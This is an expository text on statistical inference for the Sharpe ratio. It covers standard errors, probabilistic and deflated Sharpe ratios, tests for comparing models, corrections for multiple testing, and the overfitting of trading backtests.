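The strategy with six monthly returns in the earlier worked example had a monthly ratio of 0.5 and an annual ratio of 1.73. Both give a t-statistic of 1.22. A result is significant at the 5% level if a model with no skill would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. This requires a t-statistic of 1.96 in a long record and 2.57 with six returns, so a model with no skill could easily have produced the strategy's high ratio.

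Pav remarks that most practitioners seem unaware of the connection. Sharpe apparently missed it too, although his 1966 paper quoted t-statistics for a regression.

### The standard error

The error in a measured Sharpe ratio comes from both the mean and the volatility. The mean has a standard error of σ/√n, and dividing by σ turns this into an error of 1/√n in the ratio. For normally distributed returns, the measured volatility is typically off by a proportion of 1/√(2n), which changes a ratio of s by s/√(2n). These errors are independent when returns are normal, so their squares add up:

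standard error ≈ √((1 + s²/2) ÷ n)

Lo derived this formula for the Sharpe ratio in 2002. Pav writes that Johnson and Welch had published the equivalent result for the t-statistic about 60 years earlier.

The volatility term, s²/2, hardly matters for daily returns. An annual ratio of 1 is a daily ratio of 0.063, which makes the term only 0.002. The standard error of an annual ratio is then about 1/√years. A measured ratio of 1.0 over five years has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.9, so the model could be nearly worthless or excellent.

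Even very long records leave some doubt. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* calculates annual ratios from daily US returns since 1926, with standard errors of 0.10. The market's ratio of 0.64 is clearly positive. But buying small companies and shorting large ones had a ratio of 0.14 and a t-statistic of 1.4, which is not significant. If the true ratio is 0.14, the record would have to be about 200 years long to have an even chance of showing a significant result.

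### How many years a model needs

A model with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs a record of (1.96 ÷ 0.5)², or about 15, years for its expected t-statistic to reach 1.96. A model with a true ratio of 1 needs about four years. At these lengths, each model's t-statistic is as likely to fall below 1.96 as above it.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real effect. The table uses Pav's figures for a 5%-level test of whether the ratio differs from zero in either direction.

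| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years for 50% power | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A one-sided test, which looks only for positive ratios, needs about 2.7 ÷ S² years of data for 50% power, where S is the annual ratio. A ratio of 0.5 requires about 11 years. Pav imagines hedge-fund investors who apply this test after one year. A manager with a true ratio of 1.65, which Pav considers very good, would have only an even chance of passing.

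### What more frequent data add

Switching from monthly to daily returns multiplies the number of observations by 21 but barely improves the test. The average growth rate of an account depends only on its starting value, its final value and the time between them, because the values in between cancel out when the log returns are added up. More frequent data improve the estimate of volatility, but error in that estimate contributes little to the error in the Sharpe ratio unless the ratio is high.

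In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado tabulates how long a record must be for a measured Sharpe ratio to be significantly above zero in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With normally distributed returns, an annual ratio of 1 requires 2.90 years of monthly returns, 2.75 years of weekly returns or 2.71 years of daily returns. Using daily instead of monthly returns shortens the required record by a larger proportion when the ratio is 5, from 0.30 years to 0.12.

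More frequent trading is different from more frequent measurement. It can shorten the time needed, because extra independent bets raise the annual Sharpe ratio.

Volatile days also tend to follow volatile days. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a standard error that allows for this. It also shows that the usual theory, in which errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, holds only if the average squared return converges at that rate too. If extreme returns are common enough, it doesn't, and a longer record may reduce the error less than the formula implies.

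### Skewed and fat-tailed returns

Many trading strategies make small gains most of the time and occasionally suffer a large loss. Their returns have negative skewness. A record that happens to contain few of the large losses has both a higher mean and a lower volatility than it should, so the two errors reinforce each other. Fat tails, meaning more extreme returns than a normal distribution would produce, make the volatility estimate less reliable. Mertens's formula allows for both:

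standard error ≈ √((1 − γ₃s + (γ₄ − 1)s²/4) ÷ n)

Here γ₃ is the skewness and γ₄ is the kurtosis, a measure of how fat the tails are. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, which reduces the formula to Lo's.

López de Prado applies the formula to a fund with 24 monthly returns, a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.458 and an annual ratio of 1.59. The returns have a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. The standard error of the monthly ratio is 0.34; it would be 0.22 if the returns were normally distributed.

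The correction is much smaller for daily returns, because s is smaller. At an annual ratio of 1, a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 13 raise the standard error by only about 4%. Pav also warns that researchers have to estimate skewness from the same data, and that the estimate is poor when skewness is extreme. A strategy prone to rare large losses may show no negative skewness until one occurs.

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, turned this standard error into the probabilistic Sharpe ratio. It compares a measured ratio s with a benchmark ratio s*:

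PSR = Φ((s − s*) × √(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − γ₃s + (γ₄ − 1)s²/4))

Φ converts the number of standard errors between s and s* into a probability, using the normal distribution. With a benchmark of zero, the fund with 24 returns has a PSR of 91.3%, below the usual 95% threshold. A fund with the same ratio and normally distributed returns would have a PSR of 98.2%.

Solving the formula for n gives the minimum track record length, the number of returns at which the PSR reaches a chosen level:

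minimum length = 1 + (1 − γ₃s + (γ₄ − 1)s²/4) × (z ÷ (s − s*))²

For a level of 95%, z is 1.645. The fund needs about 35 months, whereas one with normal returns would need about 15.

The choice of benchmark can matter more than the correction. López de Prado calculates the PSR for 32 hedge-fund indices from 2000 to 2011 and finds that 28 pass at the 95% level against a benchmark of zero, but only nine pass against an annual ratio of 0.5. The convertible-bond arbitrage index, with an annual ratio of 0.875, needs about seven years of data to pass against zero and 39 years against 0.5.

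### The 2026 revision

López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) argue in *Sharpe Ratio Inference* that most conclusions from Sharpe ratios rest on bad statistics. They list five mistakes: reporting a ratio without its significance, assuming that returns are independent and normal, ignoring the power of the test and the length of record it needs, treating a p-value as the probability that a strategy has no skill, and ignoring how many strategies the researcher tried before choosing one.

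The working paper *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* recommends reporting the ratio with the statistics needed to interpret it, including the probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR), the minimum track record length, and estimates of how many apparent discoveries are false. In the paper's simulations, the corrected methods were more reliable than ordinary t-tests.

The new standard error also allows for serial correlation. Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, had pointed out that Opdyke's formula for serially correlated returns was wrong because it was the same as the formula for independent returns. López de Prado's earlier slides had cited Opdyke's work as proof that Mertens's formula already covered serial correlation.

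skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a set of programming notes based on the 2026 paper, works through the fund with 24 returns again, this time with a correlation of 0.2 between one month's return and the next. The standard error rises from 0.34 to 0.38, but the PSR against zero also rises, from 91.3% to 96.6%, and the minimum length falls from 35 months to 20. The reason is that the new PSR calculates the standard error as if the true ratio equalled the benchmark. When the benchmark is zero, the terms for skewness and kurtosis disappear.

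This is correct for long records, but 24 returns are too few for it to work well with such skewed data. A standard small-sample approximation suggests that a one-sided t-test at the 5% level would wrongly pass a worthless strategy with this skewness about 10% of the time, even without serial correlation. The 96.6% figure is therefore probably too high.

A PSR of 96.6% means that a fund with no skill would have done at least this well 3.4% of the time. It doesn't mean that the fund has a 96.6% chance of being skilled, because that chance depends on how common skilled funds are. In the notes' example, one strategy in ten is genuine, with a monthly ratio of 0.5, and the test has a power of 59%. Among 1,000 strategies, about 59 of the 100 genuine ones pass, along with 45 of the 900 worthless ones, so about 43% of the strategies that pass are worthless.

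### Comparing two models

The difference between two measured Sharpe ratios contains the errors of both, but some of the errors cancel if the models' returns are correlated. For example, an unexpected rally helps both models if both are long. For independent, normally distributed returns with a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is

√((2 − 2ρ + ½(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ²s₁s₂)) ÷ n)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two ratios per period. Jobson and Korkie proposed a test of this kind in 1981, and Memmel corrected their formula in 2003. With daily returns, the terms in s₁ and s₂ are tiny, and the standard error of the difference between two annual ratios is about

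√(2(1 − ρ) ÷ years)

The table shows how many years are needed for a 50% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. An 80% chance requires roughly twice as many years.

| Correlation between the models' returns | Years to detect a gap of 0.5 | Years to detect a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 192 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 10 |

Testing each model's Sharpe ratio against zero and comparing the results can mislead in both directions. Suppose one model has a ratio of 1.0 over five years and another has a ratio of 0.5. The first is significantly above zero (t = 2.2) and the second is not (t = 1.1). If the models' returns have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the ratios has a t-statistic of only 1.1, so the data don't show that the first model is better. If the correlation is 0.95, the difference has a t-statistic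 of 3.5, even though the ratios' separate confidence intervals overlap widely.

However, highly correlated models rarely have very different Sharpe ratios. If two models had true ratios of 1.0 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.95, a trader could buy the first strategy, short part of the second and achieve a ratio of 1.75. Few pairs of real models offer such an easy improvement. High correlation makes the test more precise, but the gap to detect is usually smaller because models that hold nearly the same positions tend to have nearly the same ratio.

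O'Connor (2024), in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, makes a similar objection to Opdyke's test of 20 mutual funds with similar methods. With three years of data, Opdyke found no significant difference in 122 of the 190 pairs. O'Connor argues that many of the true differences were too small to detect with so little data, despite the high correlations.

Even 46 years of data may not be enough to distinguish the performance of the 12,000-feature model of the US share market from that of holding the market. In Guo and colleagues' data for 1975 to 2020, the model without a penalty had a Sharpe ratio of 0.34, and holding the market had a ratio of 0.56. If the correlation between their returns was 0.5, the difference has a t-statistic of about 1.5. The difference would be significant only if the correlation was above about 0.7.

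#### Ledoit and Wolf's bootstrap

Ledoit and Wolf show that the Jobson–Korkie test, even with Memmel's correction, is invalid when returns have fat tails or when returns or volatility are correlated from one period to the next. The test's formula assumes that errors in the estimated mean and volatility are uncorrelated, which is false for skewed returns. Its value for the variance of the volatility estimate is also correct only for normally distributed returns.

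They recommend a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the observed returns:

1. Pair the two models' returns for each date, so that resampling preserves the correlation between them.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive pairs at random, with replacement, until the new record is as long as the original. The blocks preserve runs of high or low volatility.
3. Calculate the difference between the Sharpe ratios in the new record. Subtract the original difference and divide by the new record's standard error.
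4. Repeat many times, and find the value that the size of this result exceeds in only 5% of the new records.
5. Multiply that value by the standard error in the original data. This is the margin of error on either side of the original difference.

If the resulting interval doesn't include zero, the difference between the ratios is statistically significant. The block length affects the interval, so Ledoit and Wolf choose it by simulation. They fit a model to the returns, generate at least 1,000 artificial records from it, and pick the length whose 95% intervals contain the known difference closest to 95% of the time. For ten years of monthly data, it is usually enough to try lengths between one and ten months.

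A simpler method adjusts the standard error for fat tails and serial correlation and then uses the normal distribution. In small samples, it tends to find differences too often. The bootstrap usually gives wider intervals.

O'Connor compared Ledoit and Wolf's code with simulations and formulas for independent normal returns, and the p-values agreed. He objects that they ignore the test's power. They demonstrated the test on two hedge funds with ten years of data, and O'Connor calculates that the funds' returns had a correlation of 0.00. The standard error of the difference between the funds' annual Sharpe ratios was therefore about 0.45, so only a measured difference above 0.88 could be statistically significant.

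If the true gap was 0.2, a test on such data would find a significant difference only about 7% of the time, and about one in nine of those findings would favor the worse fund. Every significant gap would also be more than four times the size of the true one. A better method of calculating p-values can't fix these problems. A paper that finds no significant difference after a test of a year or two also hasn't shown that the two models are equally good.

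### How convincing a curve can luck produce?

The same reasoning applies to cumulative profit. Suppose that a model has no skill, its average profit is zero and its volatility is σ a year. After Y years, its added profit has a standard deviation of σ√Y, so it has a 95% chance of lying within

±1.96 × σ × √Y

On a chart, this band widens quickly at first and then more slowly. The expected profit of a model with a Sharpe ratio of S follows a straight line, S × σ × Y. The table shows both for a volatility of 10% a year, in percentage points of a fixed stake.

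| Years | Band for a model with no skill | Expected profit, ratio of 0.5 | Expected profit, ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±20 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | ±39 | 20 | 40 |
| 9 | ±59 | 45 | 90 |
| 16 | ±78 | 80 | 160 |

The expected profit leaves the band after about four years for a Sharpe ratio of 1 and about 15 years for 0.5. These are the same times as before, because the final profit divided by σ√Y is the t-statistic.

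Models with no skill often produce attractive profit curves by luck. After one year, about one in six has a Sharpe ratio above 1, and after three months, about one in six has an annualized ratio above 2. Their profits can also look steady. For about 20% of these models, cumulative profit is above zero for more than nine-tenths of the record, because a curve that gains early tends to stay above zero even if its later changes are random.

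The band applies to a date chosen in advance. A researcher who checks an unskilled model at the end of each year for ten years has about a 19% chance of finding its curve outside the band at least once. Choosing the end date after seeing the curve therefore makes a lucky result more likely.

Zero is also the wrong center for some bands. Trading costs reduce an unskilled model's profit, while a model that is usually long in a rising market makes money without forecasting skill. For that model, the researcher should plot the profit above a benchmark with the same average exposure and calculate the band from the volatility of the difference.

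A researcher can compare two models by scaling both to the same volatility and plotting the difference between their cumulative profits. If both have 10% volatility and their returns have a correlation of 0.5, the difference also has 10% volatility, so the band in the table applies. At a correlation of 0.9, the band is less than half as wide.

The Sharpe ratio can also be estimated from the path of the cumulative profit curve. A model with a high ratio often sets new highs, while an unskilled one spends long periods below its previous peak. *Sharper asset ranking from total drawdown durations* (2015) estimates the ratio from how long these drawdowns last, ignoring their depth, so one enormous return affects the estimate less than it affects a standard deviation. But the method assumes independent, symmetrically distributed returns, which excludes strategies with rare large losses, where a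 robust estimate would be most useful.

### Forecast errors as returns

The Sharpe ratio can also measure how reliably one forecast has smaller errors than another. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, defines a model's "return" in each period as the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss, where the loss is usually the squared error. The model's Sharpe ratio is then the average of these returns divided by their standard deviation.

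Economists already test whether the average difference is zero with the Diebold–Mariano statistic. If the differences are not serially correlated, then

Diebold–Mariano statistic = √T × forecast Sharpe ratio

where T is the number of forecasts. With positive serial correlation, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is smaller than this, because a long run of good forecasts contains less independent evidence than the same number of scattered successes.

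Goulet Coulombe compared machine-learning models with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects forecasts from dozens of US economists. He also used the Sortino ratio, which divides a model's average gain over the benchmark by the typical size of its losses, so large improvements don't count against it. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, from 2007 to 2019, neural networks reduced squared error by more than the professionals did. But the professionals had a Sortino ratio of 1.80, against 1.09 for the neural networks, because they rarely did much worse than the benchmark.

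Goulet Coulombe concludes that models can often beat professional forecasters on average accuracy, but much less often after accounting for risk. There are exceptions. Kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of regression, had the largest average gain for GDP growth one quarter ahead and a Sortino ratio of 2.85. For unemployment at the same horizon, professional forecasters struggled to beat even a simple benchmark.

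The record is short for comparing two models. The period from 2007 to 2019 has 51 quarters, so a quarterly forecast Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.14, even without serial correlation. The period after the pandemic has only about 14 quarters, which raises the standard error to 0.27. Goulet Coulombe treats the later results as suggestive.

For return forecasts, the same mathematics shows that a test based on profit can need a much shorter record than one based on squared error. Let f be a forecast and r the return, and compare the forecast with one of zero. The reduction in squared error is

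r² − (r − f)² = 2rf − f²

The product rf is the profit of a trader whose position equals the forecast. If the forecast has the best possible scale and a small correlation ρ with the return, the trader's Sharpe ratio per period is about ρ. The reduction in squared error, 2rf − f², has the same average as the profit, because f² cancels half of 2rf on average, but about twice the standard deviation. Its Sharpe ratio is therefore about ρ/2.

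Halving the Sharpe ratio quadruples the number of years needed. If a forecast's trading profits have an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, a test of those profits needs about 15 years of data for an even chance of a significant result, while a test of squared error needs about 61. Clark and West's adjustment to the squared-error test adds back the squared forecast, f², which leaves twice the trader's profit and so gives the same t-statistic as the trading record.

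## What happens to the score when the best of many models is reported?

If a researcher backtests 100 models that have no skill and reports only the best one, its Sharpe ratio over one year will be about 2.5 on average. Readers can't detect this bias from the best model's record alone, because it comes from leaving out the other 99. Statisticians can correct for it, but the corrections depend on how many models the researcher tried, which readers seldom know. Most strategies also do worse after their backtests end, partly because of this bias and partly because other traders copy them.

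### The expected maximum

A model without skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over Y years has a standard error of about 1/√Y. If N such models have independent, normally distributed ratios, the expected value of the highest one is approximately

expected maximum ≈ σ × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratios across models, in this case 1/√Y. γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For 100 models, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracket is 2.53.

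The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) checks the formula by simulation and gets 2.50 for 100 models and one year of data. The formula is slightly less accurate for small numbers of models, giving 1.57 for ten models when the exact value is 1.54. The table shows the expected best annual ratio for different searches.

| Models tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
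| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 1.22 |

A small number of models can produce an impressive result. With two years of data, the best of about seven unskilled models has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1, and with five years, reaching that ratio takes about 45 models. A researcher can try that many without noticing, because five kinds of model, four fitting periods and five position rules make 100 combinations.

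The bias also distorts comparisons between research teams. Suppose two teams have five years of data and no skill, and one tries ten models while the other tries 1,000. The second team's best Sharpe ratio will be about 0.75 higher on average, only because it tried more models.

Cumulative profit has the same bias. If every model has a volatility of 10% a year, the best of 100 unskilled models gains about 25% of the stake in one year and 57% in five. Choosing by profit also favors volatile models. If half the models have a volatility of 5% and the other half 20%, the most profitable model after one year almost always comes from the volatile half and gains about 45% on average.

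Choosing the model with the highest measured Sharpe ratio still helps if some models are better than others. Suppose the true ratios of 100 models vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. With five years of data, the highest measured ratio averages about 1.36, and the true ratio of the model that achieved it averages about 0.42. The chosen model is useful on average, but its measured ratio is about three times its true ratio.

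### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for both selection and non-normal returns. Their correction is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio with the expected maximum as its benchmark. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, list its six inputs. Four come from the chosen model's record: its Sharpe ratio, the number of returns, their skewness and their kurtosis. The other two are the number of independent trials (backtests) in the search and the variance of their Sharpe ratios.

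The researcher calculates the expected maximum Sharpe ratio from the number of trials and the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios, then uses it as the benchmark when calculating the probabilistic Sharpe ratio. A result above 0.95 counts as significant at the 5% level.

*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* gives the example of a model with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, or about five years. Its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The researcher chose it from 100 trials whose annual ratios had a variance of 0.5. The expected maximum ratio is √0.5 × 2.53, or 1.79. The model's ratio is 1.28 standard errors above this, so its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.90 and it fails the test. It would have passed easily against a benchmark of zero.

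The blog post interprets 0.90 as a 90% chance that the model's true ratio is positive, which is the usual mistake about p-values.

The deflated ratio depends heavily on the number of trials and the variance of their Sharpe ratios. With ten trials instead of 100, it would be 0.99, and with 1,000 it would be 0.64. The variance matters about as much. If none of the models had skill, their ratios over five years would have a variance of about 0.2, not 0.5. Using 0.2 raises the deflated ratio from 0.90 to 0.99, which is enough for the model to pass.

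A variance above 0.2 might mean that some of the models really are better than others, or that some do worse than random guessing. Either way, the higher variance raises the benchmark, even though differences in true skill don't make an unskilled model any more likely to score well by luck. The method can therefore be too harsh on a search that included some good models.

### Counting the trials

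López de Prado and Lewis note that researchers often fail to record or report their trials, through anything from negligence to fraud. A reader who doesn't know the number of trials can instead calculate how many would explain the result. With the variance of 0.5, the model in the example passes if the researcher ran up to about 45 trials. A reader who suspects there were more should not be convinced.

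Even a complete record of the models tried doesn't show how many independent trials they amount to. A model that averages the last 50 days of returns makes nearly the same trades as one that averages the last 51, so trying both adds little to the chance of a lucky result. If every pair of models has a correlation of ρ, the expected maximum Sharpe ratio is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent models. For 100 unskilled models and one year of data, the expected maximum is 2.53 if the models are independent and 0.80 if their correlation is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.79, about the same as for 16 independent models.

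López de Prado and Lewis sort similar trials into clusters and use the number of clusters as an estimate of the number of independent trials. They convert the correlation ρ between two trials' returns into a distance, √(½(1 − ρ)), which is zero for perfectly correlated trials and 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. They then treat two trials as similar if their distances to all the other trials are similar. They use an algorithm to try different numbers of clusters and find groups whose members are close to one another and far from the nearest other group.

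If the number of trials is the number of clusters, the variance must also be computed across clusters. Correlated models have similar ratios, so the variance across individual trials is smaller than it would be for independent models. In the example with 100 models and a correlation of 0.5, that smaller variance already gives the correct expected maximum of 1.79. Reducing the number of trials from 100 to 16 as well would correct for the same correlation twice and lower the benchmark to 1.27.

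### Testing all the models together

Another approach is to resample the models' returns, which accounts for their correlations without counting independent trials. The econometrician Halbert White published the best-known test of this kind, the reality check, in 2000. It tests the hypothesis that no model in the search beats a benchmark, and it works for squared errors as well as profits.

The researcher first calculates each model's average margin over the benchmark and records the largest. The researcher then draws blocks of dates at random, as in Ledoit and Wolf's bootstrap, using the same dates for every model. Subtracting each model's original average from its resampled average shows what luck alone could produce. The researcher records the largest difference and repeats the process many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest difference exceeds the largest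 original margin.

White's reality check requires the returns of every model tried, and it assumes that returns behave in much the same way throughout the record. It also treats every model as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark, including those that clearly lost money. If a researcher adds 50 volatile, terrible models, they will often produce the largest resampled figure, which makes a good model look less significant. Peter Hansen addressed this weakness in 2005 with his test for superior predictive ability.

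Hansen's test divides each model's average by its standard error, so volatile models no longer dominate the result. It also doesn't treat a model as equal to the benchmark if the model's t-statistic is below −√(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of returns. This threshold is about −2 for five years of daily data. Hansen's test is therefore usually less strict than White's when the search includes many bad models.

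Pav (2019), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, considers these bootstrap tests robust but too slow for hundreds or thousands of models. He proposes a faster test that asks how surprising the winner's ratio is, given that it won. If the models are independent and the hypothesis is that the winner has no skill, the p-value is

p = (1 − Φ(t₁)) ÷ (1 − Φ(t₂))

where t₁ and t₂ are the t-statistics of the best model and the runner-up. If the best has a t-statistic of 3.0 and the runner-up 2.5, the p-value is 0.22. If the runner-up has only 1.0, it is 0.009. For correlated models, the test also needs the correlation of the winner's returns with those of each other model.

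In Pav's simulations, the test's false positive rate for unskilled models was about what it was designed to be. The test was good at detecting a single outstanding model but bad at detecting skill when all the models had similar true Sharpe ratios. This seriously limits its use for comparing forecasting models, because the leading ones are often variations on the same idea.

### Harvey and Liu's haircut

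Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, argue that the reduction in a backtested Sharpe ratio should depend on the strength of the evidence, and that cutting every ratio in half, as some investors do, is a serious mistake. They convert the ratio into a t-statistic, find its p-value, and raise the p-value to allow for the number of tests. The reduced ratio is the one that would have had this higher p-value in a single test.

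In their example, a strategy has an annual ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, which gives a p-value of 0.0008. If the researcher chose it from 200 independent strategies, the chance that at least one would do as well by luck is

1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.15

A single strategy with a p-value of 0.15 would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 over the same period, so the reduction, or haircut, is almost 60%.

Harvey and Liu apply the method to three well-known ways of choosing US shares. If the researcher ran 50 tests, the Sharpe ratio for buying shares with high earnings relative to their prices and shorting those with low relative earnings falls from 0.43 to 0.21. The ratio for momentum falls from 0.67 to 0.54, and the ratio for a strategy that favors shares with low exposure to the market falls from 0.78 to 0.72.

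They conclude that the haircut is at most 25% for ratios above 1.0 and usually more than 50% for ratios below 0.4, but these figures apply only to long records. With 100 independent tests, their method reduces a ratio of 1.0 to about 0.75 if there are 20 years of data, and to 0.04 if there are five. Most tests of new forecasting models cover five years or less, so a ratio of 1.0 from a large search is almost worthless as evidence.

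#### Which mistake to guard against

The method above is close to the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Harvey and Liu also consider two less strict corrections and compare all three on six strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Without correction, five are significant at the 5% level. Bonferroni multiplies each p-value by six, and only the smallest stays below 0.05.

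Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. The second strategy passes because 0.009 × 5 is 0.045. Like Bonferroni, Holm's method limits the chance of one or more false discoveries to 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli (BHY) correction instead limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. Four of the six strategies pass it. The correction is valid for any correlation between the tests, while the simple formula in the haircut example requires independent tests.

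Harvey and Liu prefer BHY because they think asset managers can tolerate some false discoveries. They compare a ban on any false discovery to the standards for a space mission, where one faulty part could be catastrophic. López de Prado and Lewis disagree because researchers usually show investors only the best strategy from a search. If that strategy is worthless, the investor gets no benefit from the good ones the researcher didn't offer.

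The right choice depends on how the models that pass will be used. A firm that trades 50 of them can accept a few worthless ones, but a paper that reports a single winner should limit the chance that this model was lucky, which supports López de Prado and Lewis's position.

The table shows the Sharpe ratio needed to pass each test with 20 years of monthly data and 300 tests. The first three figures follow from Harvey and Liu's minimum returns at a volatility of 10%. The last assumes normally distributed returns and 300 independent models without skill.

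| Test at the 5% level | Annual Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|
| Single test, ignoring the search | 0.44 |
| BHY | 0.74 |
| Bonferroni | 0.84 |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.95 | 1.02 |

The deflated Sharpe ratio is much stricter here than its nominal 5% level. The best of 300 unskilled models would have a ratio above 0.80 in 5% of searches, but above 1.02, the test's threshold, in fewer than one in 1,000. The method subtracts the expected maximum and then requires a margin based on the standard error of a single ratio. That margin is larger than necessary because the best of 300 ratios varies only about 40% as much as a single ratio. López de Prado and Lewis favor caution, but a researcher using this test will also reject many good models.

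### Fresh data

A researcher can avoid these corrections by choosing a model on one set of data and testing only that model on another. The Sharpe ratio on the second set has no selection bias, however many models were in the search. If the researcher tests all 100 models on the second set and reports the best, the bias returns in full.

A researcher whose model fails on the held-out data may revise it and try again, which makes the test part of the search. Harvey and Liu warn that outsiders can't tell whether this has happened. Even a single test on past data isn't entirely out of sample, because the researcher already knows what happened to the economy. Holding data back also weakens the original search. With 1,000 observations, holding back half may cause the search to miss good models, while holding back only 100 makes it hard to tell which of the selected models are good.

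### Overfitting within one model

A backtest on in-sample data exaggerates performance even if the researcher tries only one model, because the fitted coefficients partly reflect noise that won't recur. Counting this as a single trial misses the bias, because fitting in effect searches every possible set of coefficients.

Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, calculate the replication ratio, the share of a model's in-sample Sharpe ratio that should remain on new data. This share rises with the length of the record and the model's true Sharpe ratio, and falls as the number of signals grows.

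They tested the idea on 12 commodity futures from 1998 to 2023. The signals were each contract's Sharpe ratios over the past five days, the past year and the past five years. The full model used all 36 signals and a constant to forecast each contract, which required 12 × 37 = 444 coefficients. A pooled model forecast each contract from only its own three signals, with the same weights for every contract, so it needed three coefficients.

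| Model | Coefficients | In-sample ratio | Out-of-sample ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 444 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Pooled | 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The full model scored five times as high as the pooled model in the backtest but lower on new data, at 0.3 against 0.5. That gap is too small to show that the pooled model is really better. The full model's fall from 3.6 in the backtest to 0.3 on new data, however, is much larger than chance would normally produce.

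The theory explains why 3.6 was such weak evidence. If none of the signals can predict returns, the in-sample annual ratio is still about

√(number of coefficients ÷ years of data)

With 444 coefficients and 25 years of data, a model with no predictive ability could have had an in-sample Sharpe ratio of 4.2, which is higher than the full model's.

Jacquier and colleagues found a similar pattern in forecasts of the US stock market. They made five million random draws, each combining a group of up to 39 published predictors with a period of 10 to 70 years. On average, the replication ratio fell as they added predictors and rose as they lengthened the fitting period.

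#### The Sharpe information criterion

Paulsen and Söhl (2017), in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, derive a simple estimate of the ratio to expect on new data:

estimated out-of-sample ratio = S − k ÷ (T × S)

S is the in-sample annual Sharpe ratio, T is the number of years, and k is the number of fitted parameters, excluding any that change only the overall size of the positions. With five parameters, ten years of data and an in-sample ratio of 1, the estimate is 1 − 5/10, or 0.5.

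About half of this reduction removes the benefit of having fitted noise in the past. The other half allows for future losses, because a trader who uses slightly wrong coefficients will do worse than one who knows the true ones. Paulsen and Söhl point out that multiple-testing corrections deal only with the first half. Those corrections test whether the best possible version of a strategy makes money, but a trader needs to know how well the fitted version will do.

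The criterion can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has two parameters and an in-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.8 over ten years, and model B has ten parameters and a ratio of 1.2 over the same period. The estimated out-of-sample ratios are 0.55 for A and 0.37 for B.

In one of Paulsen and Söhl's simulations, a trader had five years of returns on 100 independent markets and had to choose how many to include in a portfolio. Only the first 50 markets had nonzero true Sharpe ratios. The new criterion produced an average out-of-sample ratio of 0.89, against 0.36 with the Akaike information criterion, a standard method that also penalises extra parameters. The Akaike criterion produced higher mean-variance utility because it accounts more for the risk of oversized positions.

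The estimate is correct on average if the parameters affect returns linearly, errors in the average returns are normal, and the researcher knows the volatilities and correlations. It doesn't account for choosing among many models, so a researcher who calculates it for 100 models and reports the highest value reintroduces selection bias.

### How much do strategies decay?

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading algorithms with their later performance. The algorithms came from Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote and tested strategies, and each had at least six months of data from after its author had finished it. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later ratios. Algorithms that their authors had backtested more often also had a larger gap between backtested and later performance, as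 one would expect from selection bias.

The 2.5% figure is weak evidence of overfitting, because a Sharpe ratio from six months of data has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even unbiased five-year backtests would explain only about 6% of the variation in ratios from the six-month tests that followed. The link with the number of backtests is better evidence of overfitting.

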